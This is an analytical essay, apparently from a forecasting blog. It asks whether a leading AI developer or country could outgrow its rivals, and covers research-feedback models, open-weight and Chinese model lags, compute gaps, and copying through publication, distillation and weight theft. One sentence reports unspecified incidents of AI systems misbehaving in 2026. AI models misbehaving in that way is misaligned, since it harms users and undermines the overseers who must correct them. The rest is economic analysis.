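| Whole economy (Bloom and colleagues) | about 1/3 | −1 |
| Whole economy, allowing for a fall in researchers' average ability (Ekerdt and Wu) | about 3/5 | 0.33 |
| AI software (Eth and Davidson) | above 1 | above 1 |
| Semiconductors | about 5 | 1.8 |

A different λ would change the values of θ but not which of them are above 1.

The figure for semiconductors comes from comparing two growth rates. Chip efficiency doubled about every 18 months, while the workforce that designed the chips grew only a fifth as fast. The researcher Carl Shulman, interviewed on the Dwarkesh Podcast, gave a similar figure, four to five doublings of computing power for each doubling of labour. Both figures rest on the assumption that the industry's own researchers produced all the progress, although some of it may have come from advances in other industries.

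For AI software, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson found in 2025 that the computing power needed for a given capability had roughly halved each year. The number of AI researchers had grown a little more slowly than software efficiency, which puts the return just above 1. But researchers also had far more computing power for experiments each year. If those extra experiments produced some of the progress, the return to adding researchers alone is lower, and even a small reduction would put it below 1.

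Ekerdt and Wu argue that as research expanded, it drew in people who were less able on average, which made each additional researcher look less productive. An AI developer can avoid this problem by running more copies of its best model.

Feedback increases the advantage of having more computers even when θ is below 1. If θ is 0.6 and there is no feedback, a developer with twice as many researchers ends up with technology 1.5 times as good. If the researchers are AI systems whose numbers rise with the quality of the software, a developer with twice as many computers ends up with technology 2.8 times as good. The advantage still settles at a fixed ratio, but a considerably larger one.

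### Experiments and other limits on research

AI researchers need computers for testing ideas as well as for running themselves. Suppose that research effort depends equally on the number of researchers and the computing power available for experiments:

research effort = researchers^½ × experimental computing^½

If the number of computers stays the same and better software doubles the number of researchers, research effort rises by only 41 percent. This corresponds to s = ½, so the return to research would have to exceed 2 for the feedback to accelerate. If experiments and researchers cannot replace each other at all, additional researchers eventually add nothing, and s falls to 0. Better software could also reduce the computing each experiment needs, which would bring s back towards 1. The same calculation applies if people still have to do part of the work.

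Data may be a separate limit. Trammell and Korinek suggest that AI progress may depend on data from using AI in the real economy. If so, even a very large number of brilliant AI researchers would have to wait for the economy to produce more.

Some research also has to happen in order, because the result of one experiment determines the next. If this sets a maximum speed for progress, a leader and a follower with enough researchers will both reach it and then improve at the same rate, so the ratio between them will stop changing. The estimates above cannot exclude this, because they give only the ratio of λ to 1−φ, which can be the same whether both numbers are large or close to zero. If both are close to zero, extra researchers hardly speed up progress.

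Trammell and Korinek also explain why AI could face weaker limits than human researchers. People can share ideas only slowly, by speaking and writing, but a developer could combine its computing power into larger systems instead of running more separate ones, which would raise λ. Larger systems might also consider combinations of ideas too big for one person to keep in mind, which would raise φ. Neither effect is certain, and copies that duplicate one another's work would lower λ.

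### Investing in more computers

The discussion so far has assumed that the developer has a fixed number of computers, but it can also buy more. Trammell and Korinek estimate that if AI software matched the human brain in ability and efficiency, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million AI researchers, roughly as many as there are human researchers in the world. This capacity had doubled about every ten months for six years. Human populations cannot grow nearly as fast. In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, Shulman puts the limit at around 4 percent a year, which would double a population in about 18 years.

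The estimate of 10 million researchers assumes that the brain does 10¹⁵ operations a second. If the true number is ten times higher, the same chips could run only a million.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, work out when investment makes growth hyperbolic. In their model, AI can do all the work that people do, so output depends only on technology and capital, which includes computers and other machines:

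Y = A · K^β

If people reinvest a constant share of output, capital grows in proportion to output, which gives

K ∝ A^(1/(1−β))

Research spending also rises in proportion to output, so s is 1/(1−β). This has the same form as the Malthusian result, with machines in place of people. Erdil and Besiroglu write the condition for hyperbolic growth as λ/φ + β > 1. Their φ corresponds to 1−φ in the equations here, so their condition is equivalent to θ > 1.

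| β | s | Return to research needed for θ > 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| 0.68 | 3.1 | 0.32 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.05 |

In today's economy, capital earns about a third of output, because machines still need people to work with them. If machines could do all the work, doubling them would nearly double output, and β would be close to 1. Trammell and Korinek put the share of natural resources in the economy below 5 percent, which suggests a β of about 0.95. Even the low return that Bloom and colleagues found would then be several times the minimum for hyperbolic growth.

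The feedback is therefore much stronger when AI can automate the whole economy than when it only improves its own software. But automating the economy requires building factories, mines and power stations, which takes longer than copying software.

In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *AGI is still 30 years away*, economists Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil doubt that software improvements alone could cause very fast growth. Besiroglu compares talk of an "intelligence explosion" to calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion", when farming, transport, law and finance were all changing too. They expect progress to require more hardware, data and production at the same time. Erdil thinks the smallest self-sustaining AI economy could be much smaller than the world, but probably not as small as one industrial city in a desert. If that is right, a country or a group of allies is more likely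 than a single company to have everything such an economy needs.

A company also has to earn or borrow the money for its computers. Shulman told 80,000 Hours that doubling computing had historically raised the computer industry's revenue by about 15 percent. At that rate, revenue would not keep up with the cost of further doublings unless computing became much cheaper. Shulman expects that as AI becomes able to do more kinds of work, doubling computing will come to at least double revenue.

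### Whether one country could outgrow the rest

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay from a research organisation, argues for divergence from the mathematics of growth, not from the history of isolated regions. It assumes that each country's output follows

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k · Y₀ · t)

where Y₀ is the country's starting output and k is the same everywhere. The growth rate of output is then proportional to output, which corresponds to θ = 2 with output in place of technology. The larger economy grows faster, and its share of world output approaches 100 percent.

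The time this takes depends on the size of the initial lead. In the table, two economies exchange nothing, and the larger one grows until it produces 99 percent of the total.

| Starting shares | Growth of the larger economy | Growth of the smaller economy | Growth of total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 40% | 196-fold | 3-fold | 119-fold |
| 55% and 45% | 441-fold | 5-fold | 245-fold |
| 51% and 49% | 2,401-fold | 25-fold | 1,237-fold |

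A narrow lead would eventually have the same result as a wide one, but only after far more growth.

Countries also trade, so a leader's advantage depends on the size of its trading bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and the countries that produce the rest could outgrow it by trading with one another. Forethought argues that leading in AI could lift the American share above half. Britain's share of the world economy rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Forethought estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 percent. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

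No country makes everything it needs, so cutting off trade would reduce its output. Forethought considers a case in which the loss of trade temporarily cuts every country's output to a third. The leader would keep its share of total output, and if its economy were doubling every year, it would recover in less than two years. This calculation is reasonable if the leader can rebuild the missing industries. But advanced chips depend on machines and skills from many countries, and a leader that could not replace one of them might stop growing altogether.

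Forethought considers copying the most convincing objection and concludes that the leader would need a large, well-coordinated effort to prevent it. Britain's experience suggests this could be difficult. It banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers, but Erdil and Besiroglu note that people smuggled out machines, blueprints and workers from the 1780s until the 1840s, when Britain gave up the bans.

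The essay also considers whether a single company could outgrow the world. Suppose a company had a monopoly on the most advanced AI and owned machines and buildings worth $1 trillion, while the rest of the world had about $400 trillion. If the company's capital doubled every month, it would reach $512 trillion in nine months. Forethought estimates that physical capital would double about once a year soon after AI matched human abilities. At that rate, the company would need nearly nine years to overtake the world, which would give rivals and governments much more time to respond. A later note in the essay says faster doubling is more plausible if a burst of software progress comes first.

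### Years of isolation against millennia

The landmasses were isolated for more than 11,000 years, far longer than any AI developer could expect to be. An AI leader would need to diverge from its rivals within a few years, which requires θ to be well above 1.

Suppose the leader's technology is improving at a rate that would double it in a year, and a rival with the same c is six months behind. Without copying, the leader's advantage would change as follows:

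| Years from now | θ = 0.5 | θ = 1.1 | θ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 times | 1.4 times | 1.4 times |
| 1 | 1.3 times | 1.4 times | 1.6 times |
| 2 | 1.2 times | 1.5 times | 2.4 times |
| 2.5 | 1.2 times | 1.5 times | 5.3 times |

At θ = 1.1, the leader would still be less than three times as advanced as its rival after ten years. The estimates for AI software are too imprecise to distinguish 1.1 from 1.5, or either from a value slightly below 1. Even at θ = 1.5, most of the gap opens in the last few months, so a single leak late in the process could close much of it.

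### Specialised technology

On an isolated landmass, technology included everything people used to feed, clothe and house themselves, so better farming directly supported more potential inventors. An AI developer's technology is much more specialised. Better software lets the developer run more AI researchers but does not by itself produce chips or electricity, and a lead in software may not become a lead in other industries.

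Trammell and Korinek show that if the return to research is one-third, automating research but not production would raise the long-run growth rate of technology by half, from one-third to one-half of the growth rate of the human workforce. That gain is substantial but far short of hyperbolic growth. They add that faster research could also lead sooner to machines that automate production, after which the stronger feedback would apply.

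### Physical limits

Physical limits prevent any real economy from following a growth formula to infinity. In 1500 the landmasses were too far from these limits for the comparison between them to be affected, but an AI economy could grow fast enough to reach one. Shulman told 80,000 Hours that the sunlight reaching Earth carries roughly 10,000 times as much energy as people use. Capturing 5 to 10 percent of it would allow energy use to rise about 500- to 1,000-fold. If energy use rose much further, the waste heat would make the planet too hot to live on.

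If energy use rises in proportion to output, an economy that starts with 60 percent of total output could reach 99 percent within this limit, because total output would have to grow only 119-fold. An economy that starts with 51 percent would hit the limit first, because it would need total output to grow 1,237-fold. More efficient machines would allow more growth, but an economy with a narrow lead might still reach the limit before its lead became overwhelming.

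A limit on technology could also reverse the divergence. Once the leader has discovered everything useful, it stops improving and the others can catch up, even without copying. Forethought argues that the leader could make its advantage permanent by claiming resources in space before that happens, since less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches Earth. The lasting advantage would then come from owning those resources, and a larger research workforce would matter only because it let the leader claim them first.

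## How isolated a leading AI developer is

Leading AI developers are far less isolated than the landmasses were, and in this respect are much more like neighbouring countries than separate continents. Their rivals can read what they publish, buy access to their models and hire their staff, and in late 2026 the closest rivals are only months behind. Computers are the main exception, because American companies have far more of them than Chinese companies do, and chips are harder to copy than ideas.

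### How far behind the followers are

A closed model runs on computers that its developer controls or rents, and customers pay to use it. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, which are the numbers that training produces, so anyone can download and run the model. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so open models' lag behind closed ones overlaps with China's lag behind the United States.

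The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It found that the best open-weight models released since January 2026 had been four months behind the best closed ones on average. Its October 2025 estimate, listed in *Open-weight models*, was about three months, and *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the change as a slight widening. On the same index, it found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023.

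Tests of hacking ability show somewhat longer lags. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. On short tasks it did about as well as a closed model from four months earlier, and on longer simulated attacks it matched one from seven months earlier. CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model for hacking at its release but well below the strongest closed American models.

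| Comparison | Lag | Date of estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight and closed, general ability | 3 months | October 2025 |
| Open-weight and closed, general ability | 4 months | May 2026 |
| Open-weight and closed, hacking (AISI) | 4 to 7 months | Mid-2026 |
| Open-weight and closed, reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | 7 months | September 2026 |
| Open-weight and closed, hacking (Epoch AI) | 6 to 7 months | October 2026 |
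| China and the United States, general ability | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 | Since 2023 |

The lag shows no clear trend. It narrowed in hacking, where AISI's earlier tests had put it at 6 to 10 months, but widened by a month on Epoch AI's general measure. Some recent judgements are less favourable to China. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, published in November 2026, the analyst Dan Wang puts the American lead at six to nine months. Parekh (2026), writing in the newsletter *AI* the same month, says the lead has grown to nine months from between three and six. Unlike AISI's and Epoch AI's figures, neither estimate comes with a published test.

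A single new model can also change how large a lead appears. In May 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that China was 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous hacking abilities. Ten weeks later, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivalled the best American models on important benchmarks, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of 35 benchmarks and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. However, Moonshot itself published those results, and doing well on general benchmarks doesn't contradict Amodei's claim about hacking.

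Estimates of the lag also depend on how it is measured. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) measures it by finding when a closed model first matched the score of each leading open-weight model. GLM-5.2 scored 51, which a closed model had first reached 3.4 months earlier. But by then the best closed model scored 60, and nobody could know how long an open-weight model would take to reach that. This method therefore understates the lag whenever the leaders have just made a large advance.

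This may explain why two of Epoch AI's figures seem inconsistent. The four-month lag corresponds to 8 points on its index, but Epoch AI also finds that the best models have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate 8 points would take about seven months. The newsletter Interconnects adds that a popular index of this kind may not represent what the best closed models can do, and expects open-weight models to stay close mainly in coding.

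All these comparisons leave out what developers have not made public. If an American laboratory has a much better model that it has not released, its lead is longer than the comparisons show.

### The leading laboratories overtake one another

The lags among the leading American laboratories are even shorter. In Epoch AI's data for May 2026, OpenAI's best model scored 159.4, Google's 156.6, Anthropic's 156.2 and Meta's 155.1. At a pace of 14 points a year, Google and Anthropic were between two and three months behind OpenAI, and Meta was less than four months behind. The margins of error are several points wide and overlap heavily, so the order is uncertain.

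The ranking of developers also changes quickly. On 19 February 2026, Google released a model that scored higher than those OpenAI and Anthropic had released two weeks before. Two weeks later, OpenAI released one that scored higher than Google's. By July, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held the top two places on another index, and Kimi K3 was third, ahead of every model from Google and Meta.

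Overtaking of this kind does not fit the pattern of divergence on the isolated landmasses, and even the copying model does not allow for it. The laboratories seem similar enough in resources, and seem to learn enough from one another, that which one is ahead often depends on the timing of a release.

### What a few months are worth

What a lag is worth depends on how fast the leader is improving. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of task a model can complete half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reports that this length doubles about every 3.6 months on mostly software tasks, and that the best public models have reached up to 27 hours. If a follower is on the same path, its lag translates as follows:

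| Lag | Gap on Epoch AI's index | Leader's task length compared with the follower's | Follower's task length when the leader's is 27 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 5 points | 2.2 times | 12.5 hours |
| 7 months | 8 points | 3.8 times | 7 hours |
| 9 months | 10.5 points | 5.7 times | 4.8 hours |
| 12 months | 14 points | 10 times | 2.7 hours |

With a seven-month lag, the leader's model can therefore do tasks that take a person most of a working week when the follower's can do tasks that take a day. These ratios of task length are not ratios of Kremer's technology level, because a model that can do tasks four times as long is not necessarily four times as productive.

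A month's lead is probably worth more than it used to be. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published by OpenAI in November 2026, records how well the company's models predict text they have not seen. METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* uses these data to calculate that the models' errors had fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as they did from 2022 to 2025. At the earlier pace, four months of recent progress would have taken more than two years. However, the data cover only one company and one measure.

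### Who has the computers

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) puts the American advantage over China in computing power at about nine to one, while Wang puts it at about seven to one. On these estimates, the United States would have 88 to 90 percent of the two countries' combined computing power.

The largest data centres are just as unequal. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates the computing power of the Horinger site in Inner Mongolia, which is probably among the biggest in China. Cottier and Bye counted the cooling units in satellite images to estimate how much electricity the buildings could use, then used estimates of Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips were inside. They estimated that the site has computing power equal to about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a standard unit of comparison.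 Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world, has about 14 times as much. The Horinger estimate is quite uncertain, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000, or about 3 to 12 percent of Colossus 2.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the Horinger data centre will grow by three-quarters, to the equivalent of 141,000 H100s, in early 2028. But the record for the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. If that continued, Horinger would fall from 7 percent of the size of the world's largest site to about 3 percent.

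A shortage of chips is the main reason. Somala and Bye (2026) calculate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei is on course to produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia. The supply of high-bandwidth memory, which advanced AI chips need, seriously limits Huawei's output. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much of this memory as China could supply in 2028, Huawei's output would be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

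The gap in computing power is smaller between individual companies than between countries, because many American companies share the American total. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much computing power as a comparable Chinese one. Smaller Chinese developers are much further behind. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

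This division matters because China could pool its computers, one of the objections Parrack considers. If the United States had nine times as much computing power as China and five American companies split it equally, each would have only 1.8 times as much as a single Chinese project that used everything in the country. But American companies can rent computers from one another. For example, Epoch AI lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1, which belongs to SpaceX's AI business.

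### From computers to faster research

Parrack roughly estimates that 3.5 times the computing power may make research about 1.9 times as fast. This implies that doubling the computing power speeds up research by about 40 percent. A single American project with the full nine-to-one advantage in computing power would then work about three times as fast as a Chinese one.

AI's current share of research is harder to establish than the number of chips. METR finds that AI models usually match or beat the skilled people it has tested on coding and optimisation tasks. Those tasks are only part of a researcher's job, which also includes choosing what to investigate. The Institute for Progress (IFP) notes that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the American government to develop the ability to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. Their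 letter is evidence that many insiders take the prospect of automation seriously, but it doesn't measure how much research AI does now.

Parrack's estimate also gives a rough idea of how much copying must be going on. If an American laboratory had done research 1.9 times as fast as a Chinese one since 2023, and neither had learned from the other, the Chinese laboratory would have fallen about 5.7 months further behind every year, or 17 months in three years. In Epoch AI's data, the average lag was seven months and the longest was 14.

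In the copying model, if the lag stays at seven months despite this difference in speed, copying must close the log gap at a rate of about 0.8 a year. The same kind of calculation gave about 0.06 for Japan after the Second World War. The comparison is crude because the American advantage in computers has changed since 2023, and skilled Chinese researchers may have got more out of each chip. But the rate would have to be many times lower than 0.8 before AI developers resembled even fairly isolated countries, let alone Tasmania.

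### How knowledge leaves a laboratory

Publication spreads ideas even when a developer leaves out the details, because just knowing that an approach works saves a follower months of trying others that don't. Forethought gives the example of OpenAI's o1, an early model that improved its answers by reasoning for longer. OpenAI's announcement included a graph of performance against the computing power used for each answer, and the graph alone made similar systems much easier to build. The Chinese company DeepSeek then built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training methods.

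Researchers who change employers take what they have learned with them, as migrants did when they brought metalworking to Britain. In AI, this movement may often favour the leader. Wang writes that higher salaries, more computing power and talented colleagues draw many Chinese researchers to American laboratories. Those who later go home or start companies would carry knowledge out of those laboratories.

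When a leader sells access to its model, rivals can also learn from it by collecting the model's answers and using them to train their own models, a technique called distillation. In written testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives, Kyle Chan described distillation as a way for Chinese laboratories to make up for limited computing power, and cited a report in which Anthropic attributed large distillation campaigns to several of them. A follower that learns this way needs the leader to keep selling better models, so distillation is more useful for keeping up than for overtaking.

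Theft could have the most sudden effect, because someone who steals a model's weights has an exact copy. Parrack warns that China could take much or all of the American lead overnight by stealing weights, copying secret methods or distilling models. Parrack also warns that laboratories are not on track to defend themselves against a state.

But stealing a model does not give the thief the computers to run many copies of it. Based on Parrack's estimate of research speeds, an American laboratory that lost its entire lead could rebuild a seven-month lead in about 15 months if the thefts then stopped. If they continued, the leader's main remaining advantage would be the number of AI systems it could run.

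### Barriers to copying

Export controls are the most effective barrier so far, because chips are physical goods that require specialised factories. Even so, Chinese companies have used smuggled Nvidia chips and rented others in data centres abroad. According to Parekh, the American government and AI companies moved in November 2026 to stop smuggling, renting abroad and distillation at the same time. If these measures work, the lag should lengthen in 2027, though chips already in China will keep working.

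Governments can also lower this barrier. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give the country more computing power than its own factories could supply until 2028 or 2029. Anthropic likewise argues that the United States has a substantial lead in computing power and that the main task is to avoid squandering it. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and benefits from restrictions on them, but the independent estimates of chip production support its description of the lead.

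Secrecy is harder to maintain because it costs money. A company that doesn't release its best model prevents rivals from testing it or training on its answers, but gives up revenue that would pay for more computers. Open-weight models add to the pressure to release. Raffi Krikorian, the chief technology officer of Mozilla, told Axios that cheaper models are good enough for many routine tasks and can cost up to 50 times less. To charge more, the leading companies have to release models that can do things the cheaper ones can't.

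### Whether leaks would stop once AI does the research

Tom Davidson, who wrote Forethought's essay on whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world, expects a lot of copying even after AI can do all intellectual work. The leading country would have an enormous supply of AI labour, but most of the world's factories, workers and raw materials would be elsewhere. If the United States led, its AI companies would therefore compete to sell their services abroad. An American AI system might show workers in a German factory how to build a new kind of robot, and those robots would build the next generation in Germany. To prevent this, the American government would have to block profitable sales, and American companies might lose the business to Chinese rivals.

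Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the writing of the scenario *AI 2027*, disagreed in a reply to Davidson. He argued that spying, leaks and reverse engineering happen at human speed. If AI made the leader's research a hundred times as fast, a rival might still need months to understand a new product, which would be obsolete by then. He also argued that leaks would become rarer, because no human employee would know the important secrets and a rival would have nobody to hire or recruit as a spy. Kokotajlo thinks it would be easier for a company to stop its AI systems from leaking than to stop a whole industry of people from doing so.

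Davidson accepted that spying and hacking would decline, but thought they accounted for only a small part of copying compared with sales and publication. He also pointed out that followers would have AI systems of their own. If AI makes invention a hundred times faster, it should speed up copying at least as much, since a copier starts with more clues.

Kokotajlo and Davidson disagree about whether δ, the rate of copying in the copying model, would rise with the pace of invention. Kokotajlo thinks it would only if the follower's AI were nearly as good as the leader's. He thinks that during a rapid burst of software progress, a laboratory six months behind might do research at only about a hundredth of the leader's speed. Davidson conceded that a six-month lead in such a burst could be equivalent to having a thousand times as many researchers, each thinking four times as fast, and that copying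 might then be too slow.

If research ran at a hundred times its normal speed, six months would produce fifty years of ordinary progress. If technology ordinarily improves by 2 percent a year, it would become about 2.7 times as productive over those fifty years. That is slightly more than the 2.4-fold advantage that Kremer's figures imply the Old World had over the Americas in 1500. A short period of extremely fast research could therefore produce a gap that took thousands of years to develop between isolated regions.

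How long the gap would last depends on what happens after the burst. Davidson expects software progress to slow eventually, which would let other countries obtain AI that is almost as good. Those countries would have time to catch up if building factories and robots took many more years. Kokotajlo expects industrial growth to begin during the burst and to be so fast that the leader would already have most of the useful machinery.

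They also disagree about how much bargaining power the leader would have over companies it needs. Davidson argues that ASML, for example, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced machines for printing chips, could demand a large share of the profits or wait six months and work with a rival. Kokotajlo thinks a company with vastly superior AI could buy ASML, hire away its staff or replace it. Davidson's case seems stronger for the first few months, because even excellent designs would not immediately give the leader the machines or the suppliers' practical experience. His case weakens if the leader can keep its monopoly for years.

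### What would isolate a leader

Three things would have to change for an AI developer to be so isolated that the history of the landmasses was a close guide. It would have to stop selling its best models, or sell only weaker versions from which rivals could learn little. AI systems would have to do most of its research, so that few people knew its methods. And its security would have to be good enough to keep out a determined state. Each change is possible. A developer could make the first within days, but a company that depends on customers and investors has strong reasons not to.

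A country could be more isolated than a company, because a government can restrict chips, sales and foreign access for every developer at once. Companies within the country would still learn from one another. Developers would then copy each other rapidly within each group of countries and much less between groups, similar to the divide between the Old World and the Americas.

The leader might also choose not to use its advantage. Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk all called for slower development in 2026 after several incidents in which AI systems misbehaved. Parrack argues that the United States could slow down without falling behind, because its laboratories could match Chinese research speed with only a fraction of their own computers. The American advantage in computers is currently large and durable, while the advantage in knowledge lasts only months. If the lag in knowledge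 grew by several months a year despite continued sales and publication, that would be the clearest sign that copying no longer kept followers close to the leaders.
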